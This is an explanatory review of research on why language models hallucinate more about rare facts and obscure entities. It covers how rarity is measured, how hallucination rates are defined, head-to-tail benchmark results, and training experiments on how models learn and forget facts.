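# Why language models hallucinate most about rare facts and little-known entities

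## What counts as a rare fact, and what counts as a hallucination about one?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the likely next word or word-fragment. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, from which it learns facts as well as grammar and style. A chatbot built on such a model will almost always name the capital of France correctly, but if asked for a little-known researcher's birthday, it may give an exact date that is wrong. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination, or a fabrication; neither word implies an intent to deceive. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, and three different titles for his doctoral dissertation, all of them false.

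Language models hallucinate much more about people, places and facts that seldom appear in their training text than about famous ones. To explain why, researchers first have to decide how to measure a fact's rarity and what counts as a hallucination, and they do both in more than one way.

### Head, torso and tail

A few entities (people, places, films, companies) appear in text constantly, and the great majority hardly at all. The first group is called the head, the second the long tail, and the entities in between the torso. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) separated the groups by ranking all entities of one type by popularity, adding up the scores from the top, and cutting the list where the running total reached one third and then two thirds. Each group therefore has a third of the total popularity, but the groups differ greatly in size. Among film titles in the database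 IMDb, with popularity measured by viewers' votes, the head has 767 films, the torso 4,113 and the tail about 7.5 million, or more than 99.9% of the total. In DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, the tail has 83% of entities.

Other researchers define the tail differently. *LUMOS* (2026) includes only entities whose names occur exactly once in the whole pretraining corpus. A film with a few hundred votes belongs to the tail under the first rule but almost certainly not under this one. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) surveyed the field in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and found no agreed definition. They argue that low frequency is necessary but not sufficient, because facts are scarce for different reasons: some belong to languages or cultures with little text online, some to narrow specialist fields, and some to events after the training text ends.

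### Measuring rarity

It helps to break a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. The simplest measures of rarity look only at the subject. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced the PopQA question set, uses monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often people discuss an entity on the web. Anyone can look up page views, whereas counting mentions directly takes heavy computation, and many developers keep their training text private. *HalluLens*, a 2025 benchmark, uses a related proxy, the position of a Wikipedia page in the web of links between pages. Researchers call such proxies popularity. They can miss rare facts about popular subjects. For example, a question about the name of a famous poet's obscure brother-in-law counts as popular if the poet is its subject. Page views also measure what people read, which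 may not match what they write.

A second measure is the number of documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted these documents by running name-recognition software over 2.1 terabytes of training text, which took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. When fewer than five documents contained both names, counts for either name individually no longer correlated with whether models answered correctly. Page views also describe only one name, so they are least reliable for the rarest facts.

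Co-occurrence is also an imperfect measure. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, 27% held some relevant information, and 40% were no help. The software that identifies names also makes mistakes, and the researchers discarded every question with a count of zero as a probable software error, which may have removed some of the rarest facts. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts co-occurrence within single sentences and allows for name variants such as "Boeing" and "Boeing Commercial Airplanes", but it still assumes that a sentence containing both names states the relation between them.

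The third measure counts exact matches of a string of words. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used a public index called infini-gram to count how often a string occurs in an open training corpus. The count is a lower bound, because it misses copies with a changed comma or a moved line break. The problem is worse for facts than for quotations, since writers can state the same fact in many ways. The index also leaves out data from the short final stage of pretraining for one of the two model families in the study.

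Exact sentence counts also vary more between corpora. Across 747 sentences from six novels, Nik Khah found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the counts in two training corpora (1 would mean identical ordering). Kandpal and colleagues compared their document counts across five corpora and found correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. This is probably because the number of copies of a sentence depends on which editions of a book a corpus includes, while people write about Dante and Florence about equally often in every corpus. Co-occurrence counts from one corpus are therefore a fair guide to a model trained on another, unlike exact sentence counts.

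### What a model can recall

Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without a search engine or supplied documents. Researchers test it with closed-book question answering, in which the model gets a short factual question and nothing else.

The test is imperfect in both directions. *When Not to Trust Language Models* points out that models can sometimes guess a person's nationality from the name without having stored it. A model may also have stored a fact that it gets wrong. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that popular and rare facts differ only a little in how often models encode them, but far more in how often models can recall them directly. In most of this literature, therefore, saying that a model "knows" a fact means only that it answers correctly when asked.

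### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model family, describes a typical order of training stages. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest. It adjusts the model's weights to give higher probability to each word that actually came next in the training text. A shorter "midtraining" stage on selected text may follow. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained as an assistant.

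Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to example prompts. In preference optimisation, it is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and shifts probability towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own responses and a scoring procedure grades them. *WildTrace* (2026) put a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through this sequence, with two passes over the fine-tuning examples, one pass over the preference pairs, then 450 steps of reinforcement learning.

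Three terms from the last stage matter for rare facts. A rollout is one sampled response to a training prompt. Its reward is the score it receives. Its advantage is that reward compared with the rewards of the other rollouts for the same prompt. In the common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the advantage of rollout *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

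where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. *WildTrace* used groups of 8; *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) used 32. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

Suppose a model answers a factual question in eight rollouts, each rewarded 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. Two are correct, so the mean reward is 0.25. Before the division, each correct rollout is 0.75 above the mean and each of the others is 0.25 below it. An "I don't know" gets the same 0 as a false answer, so training discourages both equally. If all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the comparison doesn't change the model.

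### Correct, wrong or declined

Researchers define hallucination differently. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, reserve the word for output that conflicts with the model's training text or with the user's input, whether or not it is true. By this definition, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the word for confident, plausible falsehoods. For rare facts, the two definitions usually cover the same errors, since an invented birthday usually matches neither the real date nor the training text.

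Under the second usage, a model can answer a closed-book question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain by saying that it does not know or otherwise declining. Some graders add a category for partly correct answers. In *AA-Omniscience*, for example, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) classed "25" as partly correct when the reference answer was 24.8. How often a model abstains depends partly on the instructions. Sun and colleagues invited models to reply "unsure" when they lacked confidence. When the researchers removed that instruction, ChatGPT's share of wrong answers rose by 13 percentage points.

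Calibration is a different property, the agreement between a model's probability of being right, stated or computed, and how often it is right. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. A common measure is expected calibration error, which *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence, then averaging the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, giving larger bins more weight. A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate. If it answers 1,000 questions with 20% confidence and gets 200 right, it is perfectly calibrated but has made 800 false statements. To avoid them, it would have to abstain when its confidence is low.

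Accuracy alone hides this choice. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and declined 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined 52%. The two got nearly the same number right, yet one made almost three times as many false statements. A simple identity separates what a model fails to answer correctly from what it does about it:

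**error rate = (share not answered correctly) × (conditional hallucination rate)**

The error rate is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. The conditional hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, and it measures the tendency to guess. Multiplying the share of questions not answered correctly by the conditional hallucination rate gives the error rate, which is about 75% for o4-mini (76% × 99%) and 26% for the later model (78% × 33%).

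The two factors can move in opposite directions between head and tail. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | 1,000 head questions | 1,000 tail questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 200 |
| Wrong | 80 | 600 |
| Declined | 20 | 200 |
| Share not answered correctly | 10% | 80% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 80% | 75% |
| Error rate | 8% | 60% |

The error rate rises from 8% to 60%, while the conditional rate falls from 80% to 75%. This imaginary model makes seven and a half times as many false statements in the tail, although it guesses slightly less readily there, because the share of questions it cannot answer correctly is eight times as large. Hallucinations can therefore concentrate in the tail simply because the model knows less there. The claim that training leaves models especially prone to guess about obscure things requires evidence of a higher conditional rate in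 the tail, not just a higher error rate.

From head to tail, wrong answers have become more common in some real models and less common in others. In Sun and colleagues' tests of 2023 models, GPT-4's correct answers fell from 40.3% in the head to 19.0% in the tail, but its wrong answers also fell, from 23.3% to 15.9%, because it declined to answer much more often. Its conditional rate fell from 39% to 20%. Llama 2-70B's wrong answers rose from 30.3% to 38.6%, and its conditional rate rose from 36% to 41%. By the identity, about half of Llama's increase in errors comes from the drop in correct answers and half from more frequent guessing.

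These calculations are necessary because published "hallucination rates" use different denominators. Sun and colleagues, Kalai and colleagues, and OpenAI divide wrong answers by all questions. Jackson and colleagues divide them by the questions the model didn't answer correctly, as does the current edition of their benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Bang and colleagues divide them by the questions the model attempted, which would give 8% for the invented head and 75% for the invented tail.

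The choice of denominator can greatly change the gap between models. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, Bang and colleagues reported hallucination rates of 27% for Llama-3.1-405B and 45% for GPT-4o, counting only the questions each model answered. Llama declined 57% of the questions and GPT-4o declined 4%, so their wrong answers make up 12% and 43% of all questions. Those wrong answers make up 17% and 91% of the questions each model declined or got wrong.

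## How steeply do errors rise as entities become less popular?

Studies that sort questions by entity popularity almost always find that models give fewer correct answers about obscure entities than about famous ones, and some models give fewer than half as many. Models usually make more false statements about obscure entities too, though some make fewer because they decline to answer more often.

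### Short questions

The best-known test is PopQA, from *When Not to Trust Language Models*. The researchers drew about 14,000 facts at random from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The facts cover 16 relations, such as director, occupation and place of birth, and the researchers turned each fact into a question using a fixed template for its relation. They then tested ten models of the time, the strongest of which was OpenAI's GPT-3 davinci-003.

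These models are now old, and later studies have tested the pattern in their results. GPT-3 davinci-003 answered about 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. On the same 4,000, the open model GPT-NeoX 20B got 16% right, and GPT-Neo 6B, with less than a third as many weights, got 15%. Size helped much more on subjects with over 10,000 page views a month.

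The correlation between a subject's popularity (on a logarithmic scale) and whether the model answered correctly was roughly 0.4 for davinci-003 and 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model. The correlation is weaker for the small model because it also gets many questions about famous subjects wrong, not because it handles obscure ones better.

All of this is evidence that accuracy falls. PopQA does not measure fabrication, because its scoring accepts a response if any part of it matches a listed answer and counts everything else as a failure, whether the response is an invented director or "I don't know."

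The researchers also gave the models, along with each question, the best-matching paragraph that a search program found in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. With the better of two search programs, davinci-003's accuracy rose by 7 points. GPT-Neo 2.7B with a retrieved paragraph outscored davinci-003 without one, including on the 4,000 least popular questions. Since even a small model could use the paragraph, the models failed on questions about little-known entities mostly because they lacked usable knowledge, not because they misunderstood the questions.

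Retrieval corrected davinci-003's answer on 17% of all questions but spoiled a correct answer on 10%, a net gain of 7 points. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer for 88% of the corrected questions but only 14% of the spoiled ones. Retrieval did the most harm on popular subjects, because the model could often answer correctly without it and an irrelevant paragraph could only make the answer worse. The researchers therefore tried retrieving only for subjects below a popularity threshold, set separately for each relation. For more popular subjects, the model wrote its own background paragraph before answering. This combination reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike.

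Sun and colleagues came closer to measuring fabrication by counting wrong and missing answers separately. Their 18,171 questions cover films, books, academic research and general knowledge from DBpedia. ChatGPT graded the answers of 16 models, and its grades matched human grades on 98% of a sample of 840.

Accuracy fell from head to tail, but more steeply for some subjects than others. On films, GPT-4 correctly answered 59% of head questions, 55% of torso questions and 11% of tail questions. Almost all of that drop came after the first 4,900 or so titles. On books, accuracy started much lower and fell much less, from 23% for head and 24% for torso to 17% for tail.

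Wrong answers became more common in the tail for at least 11 of the 16 models, including every version of LLaMA, Vicuna and Falcon. They became less common for GPT-4, ChatGPT and both versions of Flan-T5. The table gives four examples, with conditional hallucination rates calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Correct, head → tail | Wrong, head → tail | Conditional hallucination rate, head → tail |
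|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 25.9% → 8.7% | 73.8% → 90.9% | over 99% → over 99% |
| Vicuna-13B | 14.0% → 4.7% | 55.0% → 70.0% | 64% → 73% |
| Flan-T5-11B | 7.6% → 2.0% | 23.7% → 16.5% | 26% → 17% |
| ChatGPT | 29.4% → 9.5% | 17.2% → 10.5% | 24% → 12% |

LLaMA-65B, a base model, almost never declined to answer, so the correct answers it lost from head to tail became false ones. Its extra errors in the tail reflect only missing knowledge. ChatGPT lost even more correct answers, but it declined so much more often in the tail that it made fewer false statements there. Only Vicuna-13B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, guessed more readily in the tail than in the head.

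The examples in a prompt affect error rates, as its instructions do. Sun and colleagues normally included an example question and answer in each prompt. When they replaced it with one of the same type as the question being asked, ChatGPT's correct answers about obscure entities in the tail rose from 9.5% to 15.4%, but its wrong answers nearly doubled, from 10.5% to 20.2%.

A relation's popularity mattered less than an entity's. When the researchers sorted the DBpedia questions by how often each relation occurs in the database, they found no consistent pattern across models. GPT-4 did somewhat worse on rare relations and ChatGPT somewhat better. Their explanation is that facts involving a rare relation are often about famous entities, which have plenty of text written about them.

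### Guessable answers and shared names

Models can guess other relations besides nationality. The name of a river or village often suggests its country, and "red" is a fair guess for the color of almost anything. In PopQA, models answered questions about countries well at every level of popularity, while their accuracy on directors rose steadily with page views. Guessable relations therefore make models appear to know more about little-known entities than they do.

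Where a question has a fixed set of options, a standard formula removes the lucky guesses. If a model scores acc and would score c by chance, its estimated knowledge is

$$k = \frac{\text{acc} - c}{1 - c}$$

*CLADE* (2026) applies this formula to questions about drugs, for example which of five diseases a drug treats. On facts that the drug's Wikipedia article does not mention, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B chose correctly 25.1% of the time. Chance would give 20%, so the estimate of its real knowledge is about 6%. Scores on open-ended questions are harder to correct for guessing, because nobody knows how many answers a model is in effect choosing from.

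The mix of relations can also exaggerate the gap. In Wikidata, a question about someone's child has about 800,000 possible answers, while one about a country has far fewer. If the tail has more questions about children, it will look harder for reasons unrelated to popularity. To avoid this, *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge* (2024) includes the same number of facts for each relation in the two groups of tail entities it compares. Sun and colleagues also used every template equally often in the head, torso and tail, so a harder mix of relations can't explain the decline they found.

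Shared names are a more serious flaw. "Who was cast in Jesus?" has several right answers, because several films have that title, but the answer key may accept only one. When Sun and colleagues asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel of the same title. The expected answer was Stuart Woods. A model that makes this mistake may still know something about both books.

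Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026), in *LongTailQA*, found that between 8% and 30% of the long-tail questions in PopQA and two similar sets, WiTQA and EntityQuestions, ask about an entity that shares its name with another. Rewriting the questions to identify the right entity raised accuracy by up to 24.7%. Models with retrieval gained much more than models working from memory, presumably because a search for an ambiguous name tends to return the article about the most famous entity with that name.

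Ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole gap. On PopQA, davinci-003 answered 19% of the 4,000 least popular questions correctly, compared with 35% of the full set. If 30% of those 4,000 questions were ambiguous and the model got all of the ambiguous ones wrong, its accuracy on the rest would be about 27%, still below 35%.

Page views also cannot identify obscure facts about well-known subjects, and this probably weakens the correlation with popularity in PopQA. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024), which introduced WiTQA, measures how often a subject and a relation occur together among facts extracted from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles. For 65% of PopQA's questions, the two never occur together, so many of the questions about well-known subjects probably concern obscure facts.

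### Biographies and other long answers

People often ask a chatbot to tell them about something, and the reply contains dozens of claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed a way to grade such replies. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Human annotators split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checked them against Wikipedia. The score is the average share of supported statements:

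$$\text{FActScore} = \text{mean over answered prompts of } \frac{\text{supported statements}}{\text{all statements}}$$

ChatGPT scored 58% overall, but its score fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. The calculation excludes refusals, so abstention cannot have caused the fall. Of the studies from this period, this one gives the clearest evidence that what models write about obscure people contains more fabrication.

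Not all of the remaining 84% of statements about the rarest people were false. Across all of ChatGPT's biographies, about 58% of statements had support and 32% did not. Annotators marked the other 10% irrelevant, usually because they elaborated on an earlier unsupported statement. Unsupported statements weren't necessarily false either. Min and colleagues examined 30 from PerplexityAI, a system with web search, and found that Wikipedia directly contradicted 13. Most of the others were subjective judgments, claims that Wikipedia didn't mention, or annotator mistakes.

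PerplexityAI's score also fell by half from common to rare people, even though it could have copied the right Wikipedia page. Retrieval did much better on PopQA. Part of the difference may come from response length, since one good paragraph can answer a short question but seldom supports 40 separate statements.

Statements near the end of each biography also had less support than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that biographies open with details that appear often in training text, such as nationality and profession, and that early mistakes lead to later ones.

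Because the method checks each statement separately, it can miss errors caused by shared names. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that combines the lives of different men named Dick Hanley but scores 100% because each statement is true of one of them. Shared names are more common among obscure entities, so this flaw probably inflates their scores.

*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) extended the test beyond biographies to about 7,900 names that people had mentioned in real conversations with chatbots. More than half had no Wikipedia page. The researchers asked 15 models for a paragraph about each and used software to check the statements against web pages. They estimated each name's rarity from the probability that Llama-3-8B assigned to it, which is a crude proxy because an unknown person with an ordinary name will seem common.

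Models without web search scored much lower on rarer names, and Mixtral-8x22B and Claude 3 Opus dropped the most. In a second comparison, all eight models, including two that could search the web, scored lower on entities without a Wikipedia page. Both comparisons use a strict score, which gives a paragraph 1 if every statement in it has support and 0 otherwise, including when the model declines to answer. On entities that five leading models all described, 95% of GPT-4o's statements had support, but only 40% of its paragraphs had no unsupported statements.

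The strict score also combines two causes of failure, refusal and fabrication. Claude 3 Opus declined to describe about 16% of the entities, so some of its steep drop may reflect caution. The study therefore shows that fully correct answers become rarer for less popular entities, but not how much of that change comes from fabrication. The checking software also made mistakes. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the statements from three models that it had flagged as unsupported, and found that between 19% and 27% were not errors.

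### Newer models

Several studies from 2026 repeated these tests on more capable models. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, introduced RiDiC, a set of 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. They divided the entities into head, torso and tail by how many page views their English Wikipedia articles received in 2024. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-5 and two much smaller open models to write about each one, and graded the replies with an automated version of Min and colleagues' method.

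In English, GPT-5's score ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 on head entities and from 0.50 to 0.63 on tail entities. Its replies stayed almost the same length, with about 30 statements about each head river and 27 about each tail river. The share of unsupported statements rose from 26% to 50% for rivers and from 12% to 37% for disasters.

| | GPT-5, head → tail | GPT-5 with search results as extra evidence, head → tail | Llama-3-8B, head → tail |
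|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 0.74 → 0.50 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.58 → 0.25 |
| Disasters | 0.88 → 0.63 | 0.76 → 0.62 | 0.72 → 0.43 |
| Cars | 0.77 → 0.63 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.53 → 0.32 |

The gap between head and tail shrinks by almost half in the middle column, where the checking software could use results from a Wikipedia search as well as the entity's own Wikipedia article. In the other two columns, it could use only the entity's own article. Articles on obscure entities are short, so the software can mark true statements as unsupported. For example, GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard brought heavy rainfall, which other Wikipedia pages supported but the storm's own page did not.

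Most of the change came from lower head scores, probably because irrelevant passages displaced useful ones and caused errors in the small model that did the checking. Extra evidence can't make a true statement about the Yangtze false, so the change doesn't show that half the original gap wasn't real. GPT-5's tail scores barely moved, which suggests that thin articles were not the main reason they were low.

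The researchers could check river lengths directly against Wikidata, without finding a supporting passage. GPT-5's typical error (the root-mean-square error) was 51 km for head rivers and 99 km for tail rivers, although tail rivers are generally shorter. GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a length that could be checked for nearly all of the 81 head rivers. For the 719 tail rivers, GPT-5 gave 420 such lengths and Qwen2.5-7B gave 507, so GPT-5 seems to have left out some lengths that the smaller model stated.

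Wikidata can be wrong too. It listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long when Wikipedia gave 156. An answer of 156 miles would then count as an error of more than 9,000%, which makes average percentage errors from this test hard to trust.

Llama's tail score for cars in Chinese is 0.18 in the paper's table of results, which fits the general decline. The discussion gives 0.33 for the head and 0.35 for the tail, but the higher tail score appears to be a slip. GPT-5 comes closer to an exception, since its Chinese scores fell only from 0.45 to 0.39 for disasters and from 0.45 to 0.40 for cars. The grading may explain these small drops, because head scores were already low and Chinese Wikipedia has less material to check against. When Braslavski and colleagues tried their Chinese checker on translated statements that people had already graded, it scored them about 8 points too low.

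All of these scores probably understate how steep the decline is. Wikidata lists more than 426,000 rivers, but fewer than 41,000 have an English Wikipedia article. Braslavski and colleagues also excluded very short articles, because these would have given them nothing to check the replies against, so even the rivers in RiDiC's tail have been written about at some length.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar pattern on short questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of its Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. A model counted as knowing a fact if it correctly answered four differently worded questions about it, each in most of eight attempts. Two of the questions were reversed so that the subject became the answer. When it answered without reasoning first, Gemini 3 Pro knew about 60% of the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones.

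Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap between rare and popular facts. Among facts the model could complete when shown the original passage, reasoning raised the share it answered correctly from 63% to 83% for rare facts and from 85% to 96% for popular ones. It still failed on rare facts about four times as often. The study measures accuracy, but the failures were mostly false answers, since fewer than 5% of all responses across the 13 models were partly correct, declined or impossible to verify. However, the prompt asked only for a concise answer, so the models might have declined more often under other instructions.

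In one recent study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was more accurate about less popular entities, the reverse of the usual pattern. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to list facts about an entity, and measured precision (the share of listed facts that web sources supported) and recall (the share of facts in those sources that the model listed). They measured popularity by the number of statements in an entity's Wikidata entry. GPT-5.4's precision was 0.69 for the least popular group, 0.64 for the middle group and 0.62 for the most popular. Its recall was 0.34 for the least popular and middle groups and 0.47 for the most popular. DeepSeek V3.2 followed the usual pattern, with precision rising from 0.37 to 0.48 as popularity increased, while Llama 4 Scout's precision hardly changed.

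GPT-5.4's result may be partly due to the format. Each PopQA question requires one particular fact, but here GPT-5.4 could leave out facts it was likely to get wrong. The evidence may also have contributed. The researchers collected at most 20 web documents per entity, which probably cover a smaller share of what is true about a famous subject than about an obscure one, so true statements about famous subjects would lack support more often. The difference is only a little more than twice its standard error, if the 500 statements checked in each group are independent. At the least, the result shows that models do not always fabricate more about less popular entities when they can choose which facts to include.

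*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no relationship between a medical concept's frequency and how often models hallucinated about it. The study tested how well models, including GPT-5.2, match phrases in clinical text to codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the share of hallucinated outputs was −0.04, which was statistically significant but far too weak to predict which concepts would lead to hallucinations. However, the frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, in which doctors write "hypertension" rather than its numerical code. A concept can therefore be common in medicine while its code is rare in the models' training text, so these frequencies may be a poor measure of how often the models had seen the codes.

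## Does rarity itself cause the errors?

Models might do worse on obscure facts because those facts are rare in the training text, or because questions about them are harder for some other reason. For instance, the names themselves may be harder to process. Models read text in fragments, and Badhe and colleagues point out that a common English word often forms a single fragment while a rare name breaks into many. A correlation between popularity and accuracy can't separate these explanations, so researchers have compared models with people, deleted documents from training text, and trained models on invented facts whose frequency they could set.

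### Counting documents, then deleting them

Kandpal and colleagues used their document counts to study two families of models with public training text, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. They took questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and began each prompt with four examples. On TriviaQA, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when 10 documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. Accuracy rose with the document count for every model they tested.

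People, unlike the models, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues used a set of Natural Questions that had each been answered by five people with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and scored each person's answer against the other four. People may have done better on the rare questions because those tend to be simple and the articles on rare entities are short.

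This comparison is not quite direct, because the people were reading while the models had to answer from memory. But when the researchers included the 300 words of Wikipedia around the answer in the prompt, the GPT-Neo models also did best on the rarest questions. So the difficulty, as with PopQA, is in recalling the answer.

To test whether seeing relevant documents in training causes a model to answer correctly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document their software had matched to those questions, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many documents. It did only slightly worse on questions that had had few, because the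 first model already got most of those wrong.

The deletion was crude, removing about 30% of C4, including the many matched documents that didn't help answer their question. The second model therefore trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. The researchers compared the two models only on questions whose documents they had deleted. Without also comparing them on questions whose documents remained, they couldn't separate the effect of deletion from that of shorter training. Still, a slight general decline probably can't explain a large drop on well-documented questions. The experiment shows that models need the documents to answer such questions, but it doesn't show how much adding documents would help with a rare fact.

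Kandpal and colleagues used BM25, a keyword search method, to add three Wikipedia paragraphs to each prompt. The GPT-Neo models improved no matter how many relevant documents were in their training data. They improved most on rare facts, even though the search found the right paragraph slightly less often for those. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) found that, on seven of nine benchmarks, retrieval helped more when the model was smaller or had trained on less text per parameter.

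### How many times must a model see a fact?

Invented facts make a cleaner test because researchers can choose at random which ones are rare. Many of these experiments use a design from *Physics of Language Models* (2023), which describes 100,000 imaginary people. Each has a birth date, birth city, university and other attributes, nearly all drawn independently at random, so a model can't infer one from another. Six sentences describe each person, and each sentence follows one of about 50 templates.

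In a later paper in the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much of this information models store. They counted it in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Specifying one of the 67,200 possible birth dates in their data takes about 16 bits. A model based on GPT-2 stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, in varied wording, but only 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

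Those models trained only on biographies. When seven-eighths of the training text was "junk", storage fell much further. The table gives approximate values calculated from the published ratios.

| Training text | Times the model saw each fact | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies only | 1,000 | 2 |
| Biographies only | 100 | 1 |
| One part biographies, seven parts junk | 1,000 | 0.8 |
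| One part biographies, seven parts junk | 300 | 0.3 |
| One part biographies, seven parts junk | 100 | 0.05 |
| The same mixture, with biographies marked | 100 | 0.5 |

Junk training data hurt the learning of rare facts far more than common ones. Much of the loss disappeared when each biography began with a special marker, similar to a web address showing that a page comes from Wikipedia. The model learned on its own that the marked passages contained facts worth storing.

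A lack of storage space is probably not the main obstacle. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. But that rate assumes the model sees each fact about 1,000 times in training, and few facts on obscure Wikipedia pages appear that often.

Models also learn real facts poorly when they see them only a few times. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, trained models on facts from a Google database, each written only as a subject, relation and object. Each fact appeared once per pass through the data. The models needed 20 or more passes to approach their lowest hallucination rate, while developers at the time usually trained on text for one or a few. Even the largest model, after the longest training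 on the smallest dataset, gave false completions for about 5% of the facts it had seen. That fell to about 1.5% when it always chose the most probable next word. On facts withheld from training, every model's hallucination rate was at least 50%.

Adding facts to the data raised the error rate at any given model size, because there was more to memorise and little overlap between facts. To reduce the error rate to 5%, Hron and colleagues needed models about ten times the size given by the usual rule for using computing power efficiently. The figure of 20 passes may not apply to ordinary text, where each mention of a fact has its own wording and context.

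Varied wording matters because a model trained on only one wording of a fact may memorise the sentence without being able to use the fact elsewhere. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested this on OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from a saved point and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They showed the model each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or rephrased each time.

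Exact repetition immediately raised the probability of the right words more than rephrasing did, even in sentences the model hadn't seen. But the model usually forgot repeated passages faster, and by the end of the test the two methods had produced similar gains. With rephrasing, the model also did almost as well on a reworded sentence as on one it had read.

### How rare facts get lost

In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the probability of the right words jumped each time the model saw a passage, then sank as training continued on other text. If R is the share of the gain that remains, and t₁ and t₂ are two numbers of steps since the last peak, then

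$$R(t_1) - R(t_2) \approx a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

where *a* is the rate of forgetting. The model loses as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so it forgets quickly at first and then more slowly. A common fact returns before much of the gain has gone, and its probability builds up until the model can produce it.

Chang and colleagues suggest that a model's knowledge of a fact never builds up if the fact reappears too rarely, however long training lasts. They call the longest gap between appearances that still allows learning the learnability threshold. This is a hypothesis, since they estimated the threshold by extending the forgetting line to zero, and they note that the true value probably varies with how many related facts the training text contains. It also depends on training settings, and the estimate shrank by a factor of dozens when the researchers cut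 the amount of text in each training step to a sixteenth.

Competition for space can also produce a threshold, so that a model learns almost nothing from a source until that source makes up a large enough share of the training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people with web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters could recall almost nothing from them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when their share passed 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of four times as many people, accuracy rose from near zero when the share was 30% to about 80% when it was 40%.

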